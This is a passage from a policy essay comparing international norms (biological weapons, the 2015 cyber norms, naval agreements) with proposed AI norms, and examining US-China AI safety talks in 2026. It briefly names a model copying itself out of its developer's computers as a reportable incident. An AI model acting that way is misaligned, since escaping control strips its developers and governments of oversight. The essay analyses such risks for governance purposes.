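Sverdlovsk doesn't fit the first condition well. The breach plainly endangered the Soviet Union itself, since the anthrax killed Soviet citizens, yet the programme went on. The people who ran it seem to have thought they could manage the danger, and the citizens at risk had no say. The second condition explains the case better. A secret arsenal looked valuable if the enemy had none, and necessary if the enemy was cheating too, as some Soviet officials apparently assumed. The convention had no inspectors, so neither government could reassure the other that it was complying.

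### The cyber norms of 2015

In 2015, experts from twenty countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed at the UN on eleven voluntary norms for cyberspace. One is that states should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure in violation of international law. The General Assembly called on all members to follow the experts' report on 23 December. On the same day, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, and Russia denied involvement.

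The norms satisfy the last three conditions well. They are loose, and they don't belong to any one country, because Russia started the UN talks and the United States promoted much of the content. A later group of experts failed to agree in 2017 on how international law applies to cyberattacks, but all UN members endorsed the norms again in 2021. The norms barely meet the first two conditions. A country can usually attack a power grid without risking its own, and a country that gives up such attacks loses a cheap weapon.

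The four cases suggest that governments change their behaviour when the danger is one they would bring on themselves and when following the norm means giving up little advantage. Loose wording, shared ownership and regular meetings seem instead to keep governments talking about the norm in the same way. The nuclear taboo is a partial exception, since it changed American behaviour despite the advantage the United States gave up. Four well-known cases are also too few to rule out luck.

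### The four AI norms

| Norm | Danger to a state that breaks it | Advantage lost by complying | Wording | Who seems to own it | Regular channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision on nuclear use and major operations | Very high for nuclear use; varies for other operations | Small, unless speed decides a war | Clear on nuclear use, loose on operations | Western allies at first, now partly shared | None at work |
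| Control of autonomous weapons | Low | Large when an enemy jams radio links | Loose | Campaigners and smaller states | UN weapons talks |
| Oversight of automated decisions | Low for officials | Little military advantage, some cost to firms | Exact in EU law, loose elsewhere | The EU | Courts, regulators, the OECD |
| Controllability of advanced AI | Potentially very high | Possibly large | Loose | Scientists from several countries | A new US-China dialogue |

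The norm of human control over nuclear weapons is in the best position to affect behaviour, and it mainly lacks a meeting between governments. Norms on autonomous weapons resemble those on cyber operations, in that they attract many votes but little restraint from the leading armed forces. The norm of human oversight of AI is the least exposed to great-power rivalry.

Controllability is harder to classify. People who think a loss of control would harm the country responsible see it as similar to the naval agreement, while people who think the leading developers can manage the danger and win the race see it as similar to the biological convention. Both views have influential supporters. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown while warning that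 Chinese companies might pull ahead. Trump told reporters that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their faith in AI as a source of power makes bold joint action very difficult.

### Do states only promise what costs them nothing?

Sceptics can accept all of this and still doubt that norms change what states do. On their view, states agree only to avoid what they never meant to do, so a norm that survives was never tested. They would say the promise not to let software launch nuclear weapons has survived because no president has wanted to break it.

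History doesn't support this objection as a general rule. American commanders in the 1950s expected to use nuclear weapons, and the American and Soviet navies had harassed each other for years before they agreed to stop. But the objection is mostly right about the AI promises so far, except on oversight, where governments did give something up. Even there, the EU postponed its main rule when the burden of complying was about to begin.

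A promise that requires no sacrifice today can still matter later. Suppose that in 2035 an adviser proposes letting an AI system launch a nuclear response because missiles have become too fast for people to react in time. The president would have to abandon a public commitment, explain this to allies and expect China to abandon its own. That might not stop the plan, but it would at least prompt a debate that might not have happened otherwise, and the debate would start from the presumption that a human decides.

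### The price of loose wording

If two governments can keep a norm only by leaving it undefined, they may agree on its wording but not on what it requires. Panke and Petersohn's findings support this concern, because a vague norm tends to survive a strong challenge by covering less. After several such challenges, "human control" might require only that a person switched the system on.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann would answer that arguments over how to apply a norm can add to its content, as the Myanmar dispute did, as well as reduce it. But that dispute was public and concerned an event everyone could see, whereas the United States and China would have to argue over incidents that one of them may not know about.

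The naval agreement suggests another answer, which is to make a text precise by limiting what it covers. The agreement lists a few dangerous acts and doesn't try to define responsible seamanship. For AI, a short list of incidents that each government must report would be more useful than another sentence about human control, even if the list had only three or four entries, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's computers. A precise list goes out of date, as the submarine rule did, and AI changes faster than submarines, but governments can update the list at a yearly meeting. In 1973, a year after signing their agreement, the two navies extended it to protect civilian ships.

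### Verification and confidence-building

The hardest objection is that compliance would be hard to verify, since neither government will let the other inspect its software or its chain of command. The Biological Weapons Convention shows that states can break a promise about hidden activity when nobody can check it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* adds that China is extremely sceptical of arms control and has a poor record of keeping the commitments it makes.

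Lonergan accepts that the new US-China channels can't be verified or enforced, but argues that arms control is the wrong standard for them. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and help them communicate, so that an accident or a misreading is less likely to start a war. They don't limit what either country builds or change the balance between the two. In September 2026, Bessent similarly described the aim as moving "from opaque to more transparency". The think tank CNAS made much the same case before Trump's May visit to Beijing, arguing in *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) that such measures could prevent accidents without unrealistic limits on military innovation.

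An agreement to share warnings about runaway AI systems answers the objection because it requires less of governments. A country that receives a warning can benefit from it without inspecting anyone's code, and the sender benefits too if the warning stops the other government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Governments are also less tempted to cheat when they don't have to give up a weapon. This kind of agreement therefore meets the second condition almost automatically.

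Confidence-building measures work best when both sides can see the event. Two captains who nearly collide both know it, so a false report would gain little. A laboratory that loses control of a model for an hour may be the only party that knows, and its government could keep quiet. In 1986, members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to make yearly declarations about their laboratories as a confidence-building measure, and the Soviet Union took part while its secret programme continued. Xiao, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, thinks the two countries also face a political obstacle and first need a way past the security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself alarm the other.

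The measures probably can't catch a government that wants to cheat, but they can help two governments that both want to avoid an accident. Accidents are a large part of the danger.

### Rivalry and agreement in 2026

These ideas faced an unusually hard test during the year. On 8 September, according to TNW, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Sixteen days later, Trump received Xi at the White House, and their governments agreed on the AI dialogue and the incident channel. On 19 November, the day the two presidents met in Shenzhen, a new American rule took effect. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese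 laboratories had been renting such chips abroad because they couldn't import them.

The safety talks survived both moves, which they might not have done two years earlier. Chinese diplomats had used the 2024 talks to complain about chip controls, but in 2026 Beijing agreed to a channel even though the main controls stayed in place. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society gives one reason for the change in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. She writes that Chinese officials first dismissed Anthropic's Mythos model as hype, then began to worry that American companies would deny China such tools while Chinese networks stayed exposed to them. This fits the first condition, since Beijing came to see a danger to itself.

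This is modest evidence that rivals can keep a safety agreement apart from a trade fight. But trade tensions had eased somewhat, so the test was less severe than the dates suggest. DigiChina contributors describe a truce in which Washington had relaxed its controls on some chips, including Nvidia's H200, and China had suspended its restrictions on rare earths until November. Both governments had reason to protect this bargain, so the AI channel may have survived because it was part of the bargain, not because anyone had insulated it. Its first session took place within the trade negotiations. The naval talks differed because officers ran them and could keep to seamanship while politicians quarrelled.

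Some AI questions can't be separated from competition. Paul Triolo, another contributor, suggests that Washington consider giving China access to models like Mythos for defensive uses. Access that helped a Chinese power company repair its software could also help a Chinese laboratory catch up. Distillation also mixes safety with competition, because a copied model is a commercial loss to the original developer and may lack the original's safeguards. American officials would write nearly the same rule whether they were restricting access for safety or to keep a lead, so Beijing can't easily tell which motive is behind it.

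Informal contacts may be easier to protect. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* describes unofficial meetings at which Chinese and American scientists and policy experts have kept discussing loss of control, terminology and confidence-building through several years of worsening relations. The participants can't commit their governments to anything, but they can have a definition ready when officials want one.

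The official dialogue has not yet been through a crisis. The United States and China have also held naval safety talks under a 1998 agreement, but Beijing cancelled them after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. The talks didn't resume until April 2024. For those twenty months, the two navies had less contact about accidents, just when an accident was most likely to be misread.
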